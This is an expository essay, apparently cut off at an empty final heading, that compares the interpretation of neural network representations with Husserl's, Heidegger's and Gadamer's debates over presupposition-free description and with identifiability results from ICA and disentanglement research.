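# Interpreting learned representations without presupposing what they mean

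## Learned representations and the assumptions made in reading them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the training procedure that sets these numbers. When the trained network processes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, it computes further lists of numbers on the way to its output, and patterns in those lists carry information about the input. These patterns are the network's learned representations, and no engineer decided what any of them stands for.

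Interpretability research tries to determine what information such patterns carry and how the network uses it. Researchers have to start with some assumptions or choices, if only about which numbers to look at, and these can shape what they find. Philosophers faced a similar difficulty much earlier, when Edmund Husserl made description without presuppositions an ideal. The difficulty is unusually concrete in neural networks, because an experimenter can inspect and change any number in the system and still not know what the numbers mean.

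### From an input to an activation

Most networks work in stages called layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers, computes sums of them using learned weights, and often passes each sum through a simple function. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each position in the resulting list is a neuron, and the whole list for one input is the layer's activation.

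Current language models use a design called the transformer. It turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a starting list of numbers, and every layer then adds two contributions to that list. Attention brings in information from other tokens, while a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. The activation after layer $\ell$ is therefore a running sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write in essence as

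$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting list. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

An activation of $d$ numbers is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and in a large model $d$ is in the thousands. A direction is a fixed line through that space, also written as $d$ numbers. To read an activation along a direction, one multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the products. Each neuron is also a direction, along one of the axes.

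The choice of axes affects how we read an activation, even before we assign the axes any meaning. Suppose two neurons have the activation (0.6, 0.8). On the neuron axes, the readings are 0.6 and 0.8, so both neurons are moderately active. Along the diagonal direction (0.707, 0.707), the reading is 0.6 × 0.707 + 0.8 × 0.707, or about 0.99, and along the other diagonal, (0.707, −0.707), it is about −0.14. Either pair of readings is enough to recover the activation exactly, but the first pair suggests that two things are moderately present, while the second suggests that one thing is strongly present.

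Sometimes a network's arithmetic is tied to one set of axes. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it turns (0.6, −0.8) into (0.6, 0). Applying it along the two diagonals instead, then converting back to neuron axes, gives (0.7, −0.7). The neuron axes therefore affect the computation inside an MLP, and Barez and colleagues call them a "privileged basis". The residual stream has no such operation, so features there may lie along any direction. Even a privileged axis only marks where the arithmetic acts, so it need not stand for one thing.

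### Neurons with more than one meaning

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. For example, a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several distinct patterns, are common. A forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, gathers the older evidence, including a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons of a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. The post also notes that single neurons do not seem easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons, which counts against treating the neuron as the natural unit. *NeuronScope* (2026) gives each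 neuron several explanations, and on three open language models these matched the neurons' activity better than explanations produced in a single pass. One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, the still unproven hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions.

Calling a neuron polysemantic involves a human judgement. Barez and colleagues define a polysemantic neuron as one that two distinct concepts both activate strongly, where intervening on those activations affects behaviour connected with both. They describe the concepts as ones that "appear unrelated from a human perspective". Cat faces and car fronts seem unrelated to us, but the network may group them by some shared arrangement of shapes, in which case the neuron has a single meaning that has no name. A list of the inputs that activate the neuron cannot show whether it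 has one meaning or two.

### Roles for components, components for roles

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches to interpreting a network. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into components and then try to work out what role each one plays. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a role, such as detecting whether a noun is plural, and look for components that fill it. They typically do this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from activations.

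The concept-based approach can only find what the researcher was already looking for, because someone must first define the concept well enough to label examples of it. Reverse engineering leaves more room for unexpected findings. Researchers decompose the network, propose a description of each part and test that description. If the test fails, they revise the description or the decomposition. However, they still rely on human concepts when they describe the parts, and sometimes earlier. Sharkey and colleagues point out that work on circuits, the groups of components that jointly perform a task, usually starts from a task that people have defined.

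Sharkey and colleagues give several reasons why a network's concepts might differ from ours. A model about 1% of the size of GPT-3 already beats people at predicting the next token of a text, which is the task language models train on. Other networks predict a protein's structure from its sequence, which people cannot do at all. Where people and networks are about equally competent, they may still rely on different cues. Image models use texture more than people do, recognising an elephant by its hide, and have identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small transformer trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers only understood afterwards.

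These examples mostly show that networks use unexpected concepts, not that they use concepts people lack. Hide and fingers are familiar, though the network gives them surprising weight, and Fourier transforms are standard in engineering. A researcher with a fixed list of concepts would still miss unexpected ones just as surely as unknown ones. Games provide better evidence of concepts that people lacked. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, cite move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised top players and whose general principle nobody has yet spelled out. They also cite work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

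*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates concepts that humans already understand from concepts they could understand given the right explanation, and defends optimism about the latter. The grandmasters' success in learning the chess concepts fits this optimism quite well, but four world-class players learning about one game is weak evidence for a claim about human understanding in general. Hewitt and colleagues argue that systems that outperform people should, if anything, widen the gap between their concepts and ours. They reject the more sanguine view that the gap will close by itself as models grow and come to share more of our concepts.

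### Carrying information, being used, referring to the world

So far, "representation" has meant a pattern that carries information about something, but many claims in the literature need more than that. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the word's uses in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy into three levels.

At Level 1, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, provided the dependence is not spurious. By this definition, every layer of a network represents the network's input, and your heart rate represents how excited you are. This dependence is easy to measure, but it does not determine exactly what a state represents. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell carries information about image edges, object boundaries and texture, so at Level 1 it represents all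 three. A Level 1 representation can also never be wrong. If a brain region responds in the same way to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces, then at Level 1 it correctly represents "face or socket" every time. This is Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) counts among the problems that any theory of representation has to address.

Level 2 concerns whether the information is usable, meaning relevant to the system's goals and in a format that some later stage could read. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain must process them further before a simple readout can extract it. For neural networks, the usual test is a linear readout, which reads along a direction. This test assumes something about what the rest of the network can read. If the linear readout fails, the information may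 still be there in another format.

Level 3 requires that the system actually uses the state, so that changing the state changes what the system does. A system may not use a pattern even if the pattern is informative and easy to read, so interpretability researchers make interventions, changing an activation and observing the effect on the output. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained probes to recognise relations between words in three language models. In the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at the best layer reached 0.98 for antonyms and 0.74 for synonyms. They then removed or injected the small set of components that contributed most to the probe's classification. They measured the effect on that classification, not on the words the model produced, so they claim only "probe-level causality". The experiment did not test whether the model itself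 relies on those components.

Even showing what a representation causes does not settle what it represents. Biologists have known for decades that certain cells in a frog's brain respond to small dark moving spots and drive the strike at prey, but they still disagree over whether those cells represent "frog food" or "small moving object". Baker and colleagues conclude that claims about content at this level are "theory-laden", since they depend on hypotheses about what the system is trying to do. They also deny that the higher levels are more correct than the lower ones; the levels serve different research projects.

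Many philosophers also require a representation to refer to things in the world and to be capable of misrepresenting them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) gives this as a reason why carrying information, and even using it, is not enough for representation. In 2023, the philosopher Harding proposed three criteria for representation in language research: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third, arguing that misrepresentation alone explains nothing.

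*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) shows what misrepresentation might look like in practice. Suppose a network judges whether two shapes are the same, and its workings almost match a simple algorithm for the task. On a few pairs of different shapes, a state that normally marks "same" appears, and the network gives the wrong label. We can naturally say the state misrepresents those shapes, but the standard of correctness comes from the algorithm, which a researcher chose to compare with the network.

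*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) takes the boldest position, defending the hypothesis that a language model's activations refer to objects in the world and have truth conditions. Theories that ground content solely in evolutionary history have trouble allowing this, because language models did not evolve. *The Concept of Representation in ML* treats that as a difficulty for the theories. The dispute is unresolved, but most interpretability experiments concern information and how it is used, so their results would be the same whichever side is right about reference.

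### Four points at which assumptions enter

Researchers can bring assumptions about meaning into their interpretation of a network when they choose which unit to examine, which inputs to use, what counts as success, and how to describe what they find. These four categories are meant for comparing methods. They are not an established taxonomy, and a single decision can fall under more than one.

**The unit examined.** Someone who reads neurons one at a time assumes that meanings line up with the neuron axes, and someone who reads a single layer assumes that the pattern does not span several. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) attributes the usual choice of single neurons, or low-dimensional summaries of many, to the influence of neuroscience. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, trained networks often match a high-level algorithm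 only after a translation such as a rotation of the axes, so a reader who keeps to the original axes could miss the match. But allowing rotations also makes a match by luck more likely.

Researchers commonly try to find out what a component responds to by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. The answer depends on the dataset those inputs come from. Sharkey and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT, in which people assigned dramatically different meanings to the same directions depending on which dataset supplied the examples. If the dataset doesn't contain what the component responds to, the top examples will still share some other feature, and the reader will probably name that instead.

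**The criterion of success.** A description of a component might count as correct because it predicts when the component is active, predicts what happens when the component is removed, or lets an engineer build a working replacement. Sharkey and colleagues list all three tests, and a description can pass one while failing another. Choosing a test also means choosing a sense of "representation", since predicting activity tests what information the component carries, while removing the component tests whether the model uses it. Plausibility is the weakest criterion because, as Sharkey and colleagues note, the examples that activate a direction most strongly often suggest a plausible explanation even when the direction was chosen arbitrarily.

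In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activation correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues think the label is reasonable at first glance, but they worry that it invites readers to assume the rest of the human concept along with the part that was measured. They would use a new word, sentiment$_M$, with the M for "machine", as a reminder that the two concepts probably differ in ways nobody has yet worked out. People would still have to learn what the new word covers, but using it would keep them from assuming in advance that it means the same as the human word.

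General terms can also build in assumptions about what a network represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) takes up the philosopher David Chalmers's point that talk of "features" obscures whether a network represents an object (Paris), a property (being French) or a relation (being the capital of). Barez and colleagues allow that a concept need not have any natural human description, yet they use "feature" for representations that correspond to human-interpretable concepts. On that wording, a pattern with no human counterpart could count as one of the network's concepts but not as a feature.

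## Philosophical arguments about description without presuppositions

The modern debate over description without presuppositions began with Edmund Husserl (1859–1938), who founded phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience. Martin Heidegger, his assistant and later his successor, objected that every interpretation rests on something the interpreter already understands. Heidegger's student Hans-Georg Gadamer developed that idea into a theory of reading, and his critics asked how a reading could ever be wrong under such a theory.

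A letter can show where they differ. Suppose Anna borrowed money from her brother Paul five years ago, and the two have barely spoken since. Paul now writes, "I'll be in town on Friday. It's time we settled things." Anna takes this as a demand for repayment, but Paul may be offering to make peace.

### What Husserl asked for

In *Logical Investigations*, Husserl (1900) argued that logic is not part of psychology. Many of his contemporaries thought it was, because they took logical laws to describe how people think. Husserl replied that psychologists establish their laws by induction, so those laws are only probable, whereas the law of non-contradiction is more than probable. He also argued that the theory of knowledge must come before psychology, metaphysics and every other discipline, and can't borrow from them, because it asks what entitles any science to its results.

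In the introduction to the second volume, published in 1901, Husserl states this as a principle of "freedom from presuppositions". Anyone inquiring into knowledge must leave out every statement they cannot fully justify by examining the experiences in which we think and know. For instance, he leaves to metaphysics the question of whether there is an external world. The principle restricts which statements an investigator may rely on, but it does not require her to have no beliefs or to approach experience without concepts.

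We justify a statement by getting the thing it is about in view. While Paul's letter is still in her bag, Anna can think that it contains the word "settled". When she takes it out and looks, she sees the fact she had only thought about before. Husserl calls the thought empty and the seeing its fulfilment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* explains that he builds his account of justification on the step from one to the other. Anna's belief that Paul wants money remains almost entirely empty, because she can see his words but not his wish.

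In *Ideas I* (1913), Husserl argued that we may accept whatever intuition presents to us directly as what it appears to be, but only within the limits in which it appears. He called this the "principle of all principles". "Intuition" here means any direct awareness of something, such as seeing a table or grasping that 1 is smaller than 2. Anna may therefore accept that these words are on the page, but she may not claim to have seen a demand in Paul's mind, because that goes beyond what appears to her.

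Berghofer (2019), in *Husserl's Project of Ultimate Elucidation and the Principle of All Principles*, reads Husserl as holding that direct intuition justifies a belief without help from other beliefs and that all other justification goes back to intuition, but that a belief justified by intuition may still be false. Husserl sometimes wrote of phenomenology as leading to "absolute knowledge", but other remarks of his support Berghofer's reading. He points out that we never see a desk from all sides at once, so perception always leaves something out. He also allows that even evidence of an apparently necessary truth can turn out to be deceptive, though it takes further evidence to expose the deception.

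Trusting intuition might itself look like a presupposition. Berghofer answers that the principle that intuition justifies beliefs also applies to itself. We grasp the principle by intuition, so if it is true, it explains why grasping it justifies us in accepting it. The narrower principle that perception justifies beliefs can't do this, because we don't perceive that principle. Berghofer's argument won't persuade anyone who doubts intuition, since they won't count grasping the principle as a justification. At most, it shows that Husserl doesn't break his own rule against presuppositions by starting from intuition.

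### Suspending a belief without losing it

In everyday life we assume that the world exists independently of what we think about it. Husserl calls this the natural attitude, and scientists share it. He wanted to study how things come to appear to us as real, and he thought that nobody could do this while relying on the premise that those things are real. He called suspending that premise the epoché, from a Greek word for abstention.

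Descartes tried to doubt everything he could to find certainty. Husserl instead asks us to keep the natural attitude and examine it without doubting it or, for now, drawing conclusions from it.

So if Anna performs the epoché, she still believes that Paul wrote the letter and that he wants his money, but she doesn't use these beliefs to explain her experience. She describes the letter as it appears to her, as a demand from Paul with a Friday deadline. That description would be equally accurate if Paul turned out to want peace, or even if someone had forged the letter. If she erased her belief about the money, she would lose part of what she was trying to describe.

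Husserl designed the epoché for studying how objects appear to consciousness, so she can't use it to learn what Paul meant or what to expect on Friday.

Some accounts of Husserl's method make it much more demanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Phenomenological Reduction*, which follows Husserl and his collaborator Eugen Fink, describes meeting the world without any knowledge or preconceptions, as we do in astonishment, and compares the change in the philosopher to a religious conversion. If Anna went that far, she could hardly recognise the thing in her hand as a letter, and it is hard to see what she would have left to describe.

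Husserl also wanted descriptions that hold for more than one case, so he used imaginative variation, which involves treating a real instance as a mere example and replacing it with invented ones. *Edmund Husserl's Phenomenology* describes this as freedom from the particular facts combined with the freedom to use any fact as an example. Anna's letter is on paper, but it could be an email. We can also imagine it without a signature, or without a request. If we imagine it without an addressee, it seems to become a diary entry, which suggests that having an addressee is essential to a letter.

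The result depends on what the person imagining would call a letter. Someone who grew up with open letters in newspapers might accept a very vague addressee, or treat the addressee as a literary device. Husserl would say that we can see what belongs to the essence of a thing and correct ourselves when we get it wrong. But we need some grasp of what a letter is before we can tell which variations are still letters, and Heidegger thought every interpretation needs a prior grasp of this kind.

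### Seeing something as something

Heidegger argues in section 32 of *Being and Time* (1927) that we perceive things as already meaningful, rather than first perceiving bare objects and then attaching meanings to them. For example, if Anna sees a letter from Paul, she would have to make an effort to see only ink marks on paper, and she would understand less as a result. Heidegger uses "understanding" for the largely unspoken grasp of things we have in dealing with them. Interpretation makes some of that grasp explicit, so that we see something *as* something.

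In *Heidegger's Concept of Fore-Structure and Textual Interpretation*, Leung describes the fore-structure of interpretation, which Heidegger thinks has to be in place before this can happen. It has three parts. The first is fore-having, which is whatever the interpreter already understands. Anna knows what letters are for, how loans work and how things stand between her and Paul, and most of this stays in the background while she reads. The second is fore-sight, the point of view that determines what she is reading for, in this case what Paul wants from her. The third is fore-conception, the concepts she is ready to use for what she finds, such as "debt" and "repayment". Heidegger says that an interpreter can draw such concepts from the thing itself or force the thing into concepts that don't suit it.

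Moods also affect interpretation. In *Being-in as Such*, the chapter that contains section 32, Heidegger says that even the purest theory "has not left all moods behind it". A theorist needs a certain tranquillity to see things as objects of theory. If Anna calms down before rereading the letter, she may notice more, but she will still be reading it in a mood.

Heidegger says that an interpreter who appeals to what "stands there" in a text will find, in the first instance, her own undiscussed assumption. Anna might defend her reading by pointing out that Paul wrote "settled", and people settle debts. But people also settle quarrels, and the word looks like independent support only because she was already thinking about money.

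### Why the circle need not be vicious

Heidegger sees that this invites an objection. Interpretation ought to add to our understanding, but on his account the interpreter must already have understood what she is interpreting. Since a proof may not assume its conclusion, interpretation seems viciously circular, and so does historical scholarship, which relies on it. He remarks that historians themselves might prefer a history as independent of the observer as people suppose our knowledge of nature to be.

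He accepts that there is a circle but denies that it is vicious. In his view, anyone who tries to escape the circle, or tolerates it as an imperfection, has misunderstood what understanding is. Strict proof is the standard for one specialised kind of understanding, which also depends on things we have already understood.

In a vicious circle, the same claim serves as premise and conclusion. Anna starts with an unspoken familiarity with letters, loans and her brother, and arrives at an explicit claim about this letter. She couldn't have made the claim without that familiarity, but the familiarity doesn't imply the claim, since someone with the same background could have read the letter as an attempt to make peace. So the general dependence on prior understanding is harmless. But a particular piece of reasoning can still be viciously circular. If Anna's only reason for thinking that "settled"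 refers to the debt is that Paul wants his money back, and her only reason for thinking he wants it back is the word "settled", she has begged the question.

In *Being and Time*, Heidegger says we should aim "to come into" the circle of interpretation "in the right way". In his view, we must never let "fancies and popular conceptions" supply our fore-structure, and must work it out "in terms of the things themselves". For example, if Anna's relatives have always said that Paul never forgets a debt, she should not let that saying decide how she reads him.

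Leung takes the demand to mean that a reader should work out the writer's fore-structure. Anna would ask what Paul took for granted when he wrote. Perhaps he wrote off the loan years ago, so to him "things" obviously means the quarrel. This is good advice, but it is Leung's extension of the argument. Leung acknowledges that Heidegger doesn't explain in *Being and Time* how to work out a fore-structure from the text.

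### Whether Heidegger refutes Husserl

Heidegger has a strong case against the ideal of meeting the world with no preconceptions at all, since a person with no prior understanding would not recognize a letter. But Husserl's principle in the *Logical Investigations* restricts what an investigator may assert, and section 32 of *Being and Time* does not show that such a restriction is impossible to follow.

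Husserl had also accepted much of what Heidegger says. According to the *Logical Investigations*, whenever we are aware of an object, part of the experience determines what we take it *as*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bilbao, which one can think of as the de facto capital of the Basque Country or as the city with Frank Gehry's Guggenheim Museum. Husserl could agree that Anna sees the letter as a demand, and he would ask her to describe her experience of seeing it that way.

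Heidegger still raises a problem for the describer. Husserl lets Anna accept what intuition presents, within its limits, but a demand that she has only assumed may seem to her to be right there on the page. The instruction to accept only what she finds won't help her catch that mistake. Husserl can reply, as he did hold, that further evidence may expose it. But he then concedes that no single act of looking can show that a describer has kept her assumptions out. This damages any hope of absolute knowledge, but does much less damage to the fallible version of Husserl's position that Berghofer defends.

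Heidegger also seems to need some of what he criticises. Husserl used the phrase "the things themselves" before he did. In *Heidegger and the Problem of Phenomenality*, Westerlund (2014) argues that *Being and Time* gives no way to tell a historical prejudice from an original understanding, and that Heidegger relies on Husserl's method of intuition in his concrete investigations. To correct her concepts by looking at the letter, Anna must be able to find something in it that she did not put there.

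Heidegger's deeper objection to the epoché concerns what phenomenology should study, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermeneutics*. Husserl wanted to study the structures of consciousness, while Heidegger wanted to study the structures of our involvement in the world and thought the epoché led away from them. Section 32 doesn't settle that dispute. Several recent philosophers, including Claude Romano, Jean-Luc Marion and Robert Dostal, have tried to combine the two positions, arguing in different ways that experience begins with what is given to us and that only interpretation completes it.

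Maurice Merleau-Ponty came closer to objecting to Husserl's actual method. Husserl used the word "reduction" for the longer inquiry that the epoché opens, in which the philosopher starts from the way the world appears and traces it back to the consciousness it appears to. In the preface to his *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), Merleau-Ponty wrote that the most important lesson of the reduction is that nobody can complete it. The person reflecting is still living in the world and in time, he argued, so her reflection is part of the life she is reflecting on.

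Anna might suspend her belief about the money, then notice that she is also assuming that a brother who writes after five years must want something, and suspend that too. But she does this in a language she learned as a child, on an evening when she is worried about Friday. Even if she can suspend each assumption in turn, she may not be able to suspend them all at once, because she may need some of them to examine the others.

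Husserl described the epoché as universal, so the objection does apply to him, though perhaps not with full force. He universally suspends our belief that the world exists, but a describer also takes other things for granted, including her vocabulary. According to Merleau-Ponty, Husserl met this difficulty himself, and it was why he kept asking how the reduction was possible. Merleau-Ponty did not conclude that philosophers should give up the reduction. Anna learns something about her reading each time she suspends an assumption, even if she never suspends them all.

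### Gadamer on prejudice

If some assumptions always remain, a reader needs a way to tell the useful ones from the misleading ones. Gadamer took up this problem in *Truth and Method* (1960). He calls these assumptions prejudices (*Vorurteile*, literally "judgements made in advance") and argues that Enlightenment thinkers had a "prejudice against prejudice". He agrees with them that nobody should let authority replace their own judgement, but thinks they were wrong to conclude that authority and tradition could never be sources of truth.

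According to Gadamer, as soon as a reader finds some meaning in the opening of a text, she projects a meaning for the whole, which she revises as she reads on. This is the older form of the hermeneutic circle, in which we understand the whole through its parts and the parts through the whole. Leung points out that Heidegger's circle instead runs between what we already understand and what we make explicit.

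Suppose Anna reads on and finds that Paul has signed with a nickname from their childhood and asked whether she still has their mother's recipe book. Neither detail fits a demand for money. Gadamer says a text can pull a reader up short in this way, when it makes no sense or clashes with what she expected. To learn from this, Anna has to assume at first that Paul has written something coherent. Otherwise she could attribute the nickname to carelessness and keep her interpretation. Gadamer calls this assumption the fore-conception of completeness. It is itself a presupposition, and a reader needs it to discover that her other presuppositions are wrong.

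Anna could also misuse the method. A suspicious reader can treat the nickname as manipulation, which makes the letter a coherent demand again. When an expectation fails, she knows that something has to change, but she still has to decide whether to give up her reading or add to it.

Leung complains more sharply that Gadamer uses *Vorurteil* for different things and relies on the shared word to connect them. Anna's case includes all of them. She has a general understanding of what letters and loans are, which is fore-structure in Heidegger's sense and which she can't do without. After the first line she makes a guess, which she ought to revise as she reads. She has also inherited her family's opinion that Paul is greedy, which is prejudice in the everyday sense and may be false. Showing that nobody can read without the general understanding doesn't justify the family's opinion.

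The complaint seems right as far as it goes. Leung adds that even if understanding required some unfounded judgements, it wouldn't follow that it required tradition, since hasty judgements are unfounded too. Heidegger himself thought that tradition tends to hide the sources of our concepts by making the concepts look self-evident. Gadamer can still reasonably make the weaker claim that an inherited opinion may be true and that a reader should test it before rejecting it. He also insists that she can never identify all her prejudices, because history shapes her understanding in more ways than she can make explicit.

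### Whether a reading can be wrong

Emilio Betti, an Italian historian of law, thought that Gadamer had given up on objectivity. Betti held that an interpreter should draw the meaning out of a text rather than put one into it, and he wanted a theory of interpretation to supply rules for doing so. Gadamer's account might explain how a reader arrives at a coherent reading, but Betti objected that a coherent reading can be incorrect.

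The American literary critic E. D. Hirsch made a similar argument in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967). He distinguishes a text's meaning, which is what the author meant by the words, from its significance, which is how that meaning relates to a particular reader or situation. Paul's letter keeps the meaning it had when he wrote it, even if its significance for Anna changes when she wins the lottery the next morning. Hirsch argued that without a fixed meaning there would be nothing for an interpretation to be correct about. He thought interpreters could guess what the author meant and weigh the evidence for each guess, as people do with other uncertain questions, but could not reach certainty.

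Gadamer answered Betti's request for rules in a letter, saying that he was describing what happens whenever people understand something, not proposing a method. He wrote elsewhere that his subject was what happens to us over and above what we want and do.

This answer to the objection is incomplete. Gadamer himself speaks of correct interpretation, and he wants to separate the prejudices that help us understand from those that make us misunderstand. Drawing that distinction requires some idea of what it means to get a text right. He suggested that distance helps, especially in time, since a reader may see through the assumptions of an earlier age more easily than those of her own. But this only describes a circumstance in which errors often come to light, without explaining what makes them errors.

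Gadamer has a stronger argument when he questions whether the author's intention is always what we want to understand. A judge applying an old statute to a new kind of case has to work out what the law requires now, even though the legislators may never have considered such a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a reader of Thucydides who comes to see that prudent reasoning is not always persuasive enough to prevent a war. She has learned something she takes to be true of politics, whether or not Thucydides meant exactly that. Hirsch would call this the text's significance rather than its meaning, but Gadamer would deny that we can establish the meaning first and only then ask how it bears on us.

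Hirsch's position is stronger than Gadamer's in the case of Paul's letter. Paul meant something by "settled", Anna wants to know what it was, and a reading that makes sense of every line could still be mistaken. Gadamer's account explains how she might notice that her first reading doesn't fit the letter, but two different readings could both fit. To choose between them she would need evidence from outside the letter, and the easiest way to get it is to ask Paul. She would have to interpret his answer too, but he could correct her if she got it wrong.

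## Mathematical results on what can be recovered without assumptions

A researcher with two interpretations of a network's activations has nobody to ask which is right, so it matters whether the activations alone could rule one out. Statisticians study a general version of this problem, in which they try to recover the hidden variables that produced the data they observe. They often can, but only by assuming something about how the variables behave or combine.

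### Looking for the original axes

Suppose two hidden variables produce a pair of numbers for each input. Each variable follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and they are independent, so knowing one tells us nothing about the other. If we plot many pairs, we get a round cloud whose density at the point $(x, y)$ is

$$p(x,y) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2}$$

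The joint density of two independent standard normal variables depends only on the distance from the centre, so a cloud of points drawn from it looks the same after any rotation. If we measure the points along rotated axes, we again get two independent standard normal variables. No statistic can therefore pick out the original axes, however much data we collect.

Suppose instead that each variable is usually 0 and occasionally 1. We can look for the axes that give the points the smallest average total, where a point's total is the sum of the absolute values of its readings. The point (1, 0) has a total of 1 on the true axes. On axes turned by 45 degrees, its readings are each about 0.71 in absolute value, so its total is about 1.41. When both variables are active, the turned axes give the smaller total, about 1.41 instead of 2. But if each variable is active 10% of the time, independently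 of the other, both are active for only 1% of inputs. The average total is then 0.20 on the true axes and about 0.27 on the turned ones, so we can find the true axes by preferring sparsity (few active variables).

If the two variables are always active together, every active point is (1, 1), and the same preference selects the wrong axes. The result gives no sign of the mistake, because the wrong axes satisfy that preference better than the correct ones.

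A network may represent two things separately even if they always appear together in the data and it is reasonable to describe them as one thing there. If every photograph of a fish in a dataset also shows an angler's fingers, a method that favors sparse representations will tend to find one direction for both. The network might still have two, and treat them differently when given a photograph of a fish in an aquarium.

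### When independence is enough

A model is identifiable, in the definition of *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), if the distribution of the observed data fixes its parameters uniquely. The pair of normal variables above fails this test. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for cases that pass it. It assumes that the observed numbers $X$ are weighted sums of independent hidden sources $Z$:

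$$X = AZ + \mu$$

where the matrix $A$ holds the weights and $\mu$ is a constant shift. Two microphones in a room with two speakers fit this model, because each microphone records both voices at different volumes.

Some ambiguity always remains, because we can renumber the sources, or double one and halve its weights, without changing the data. Forré (2026) proves in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that, under suitable assumptions, only the order, scale, sign and shift of the sources cannot be determined. In the simplest case, the sources must be independent and not constant, the mixing must be invertible, and at most one source may be Gaussian (normally distributed). One Gaussian source is allowed because a rotation can mix sources undetectably only if at least two are Gaussian.

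ICA works because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than any of the variables alone. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains that we can therefore recover the original variables by finding the directions along which the data are least Gaussian.

These results require the sources to be independent, but they don't require anyone to know what the sources mean. The things people have concepts for are rarely independent. For example, a photograph of a beach is more likely than most to contain the sea. Forré's strongest theorem allows for added Gaussian noise if the sources have no Gaussian part, but it also needs at least as many measurements as sources. If the superposition hypothesis is right, neural networks do not meet that condition.

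The guarantee disappears if the mixing can be any invertible function rather than a weighted sum. There are then infinitely many solutions, and *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) points out that they have no simple relation to one another. Researchers have restored identifiability by adding assumptions. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) restricts the mixing function. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes another approach, which uses an extra observed variable, such as a time segment or a class label, that changes how the sources behave. Unlike a time segment, a class label usually carries a human concept.

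### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

Many machine learning researchers hoped to train networks without labels to learn "disentangled" representations. In a disentangled representation of images, changing one factor, such as an object's size, changes only one number. The researchers thought that a few independent factors generate the data and that a good method would find them.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that recovering independent factors from data alone is impossible in general. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions that make every new variable depend on every old one but leave the joint distribution unchanged. The new variables can therefore generate the same images with the same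 frequencies. A method trained only on the images can't determine which set is the real one, so whatever representation it learns will be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

The proof uses the rotation example. Suppose size and brightness are independent and each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An object of median size that is brighter than 90% of objects has the values (0.5, 0.9).

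- Convert each value to the matching point on a bell curve, which gives (0, 1.28).
- Read that point along the two diagonal axes, which gives (0.91, −0.91).
- Convert back to the range from 0 to 1, which gives (0.82, 0.18).

If we now dim the object to 0.5 without changing its size, both scrambled values change, to (0.5, 0.5). Across all objects, however, the scrambled values are independent and evenly spread, just like the original values. ICA avoids this problem by allowing only weighted sums, which rules out the curved scrambling function used here.

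Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement needs inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) that match the data. They leave open the possibility that it could work in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable preference could exploit.

They also tested how well existing preferences worked by training more than 12,000 models. They compared six methods on seven sets of fairly simple images with known factors, such as the shape and position of a figure. Each method compressed an image into ten numbers and rebuilt the image from them, with a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. They tried six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices made in training. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%,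 and the seed explained the rest.

Good runs are also hard to recognise without information about the true factors. All the disentanglement scores need that information, and label-free measures such as reconstruction error did not track the scores consistently. Reusing settings that had worked elsewhere didn't help much either. When Locatello and colleagues picked the settings that scored best, those settings matched or beat a random choice 80.7% of the time on the same data with a new seed. This fell to 59.3% on different data, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score was different too.

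The methods date from 2017 and 2018, and newer ones may do better. But the theorem doesn't depend on the method, and it applies equally to finding the factors behind a network's activations instead of images.

### Sparsity and the shape of concepts

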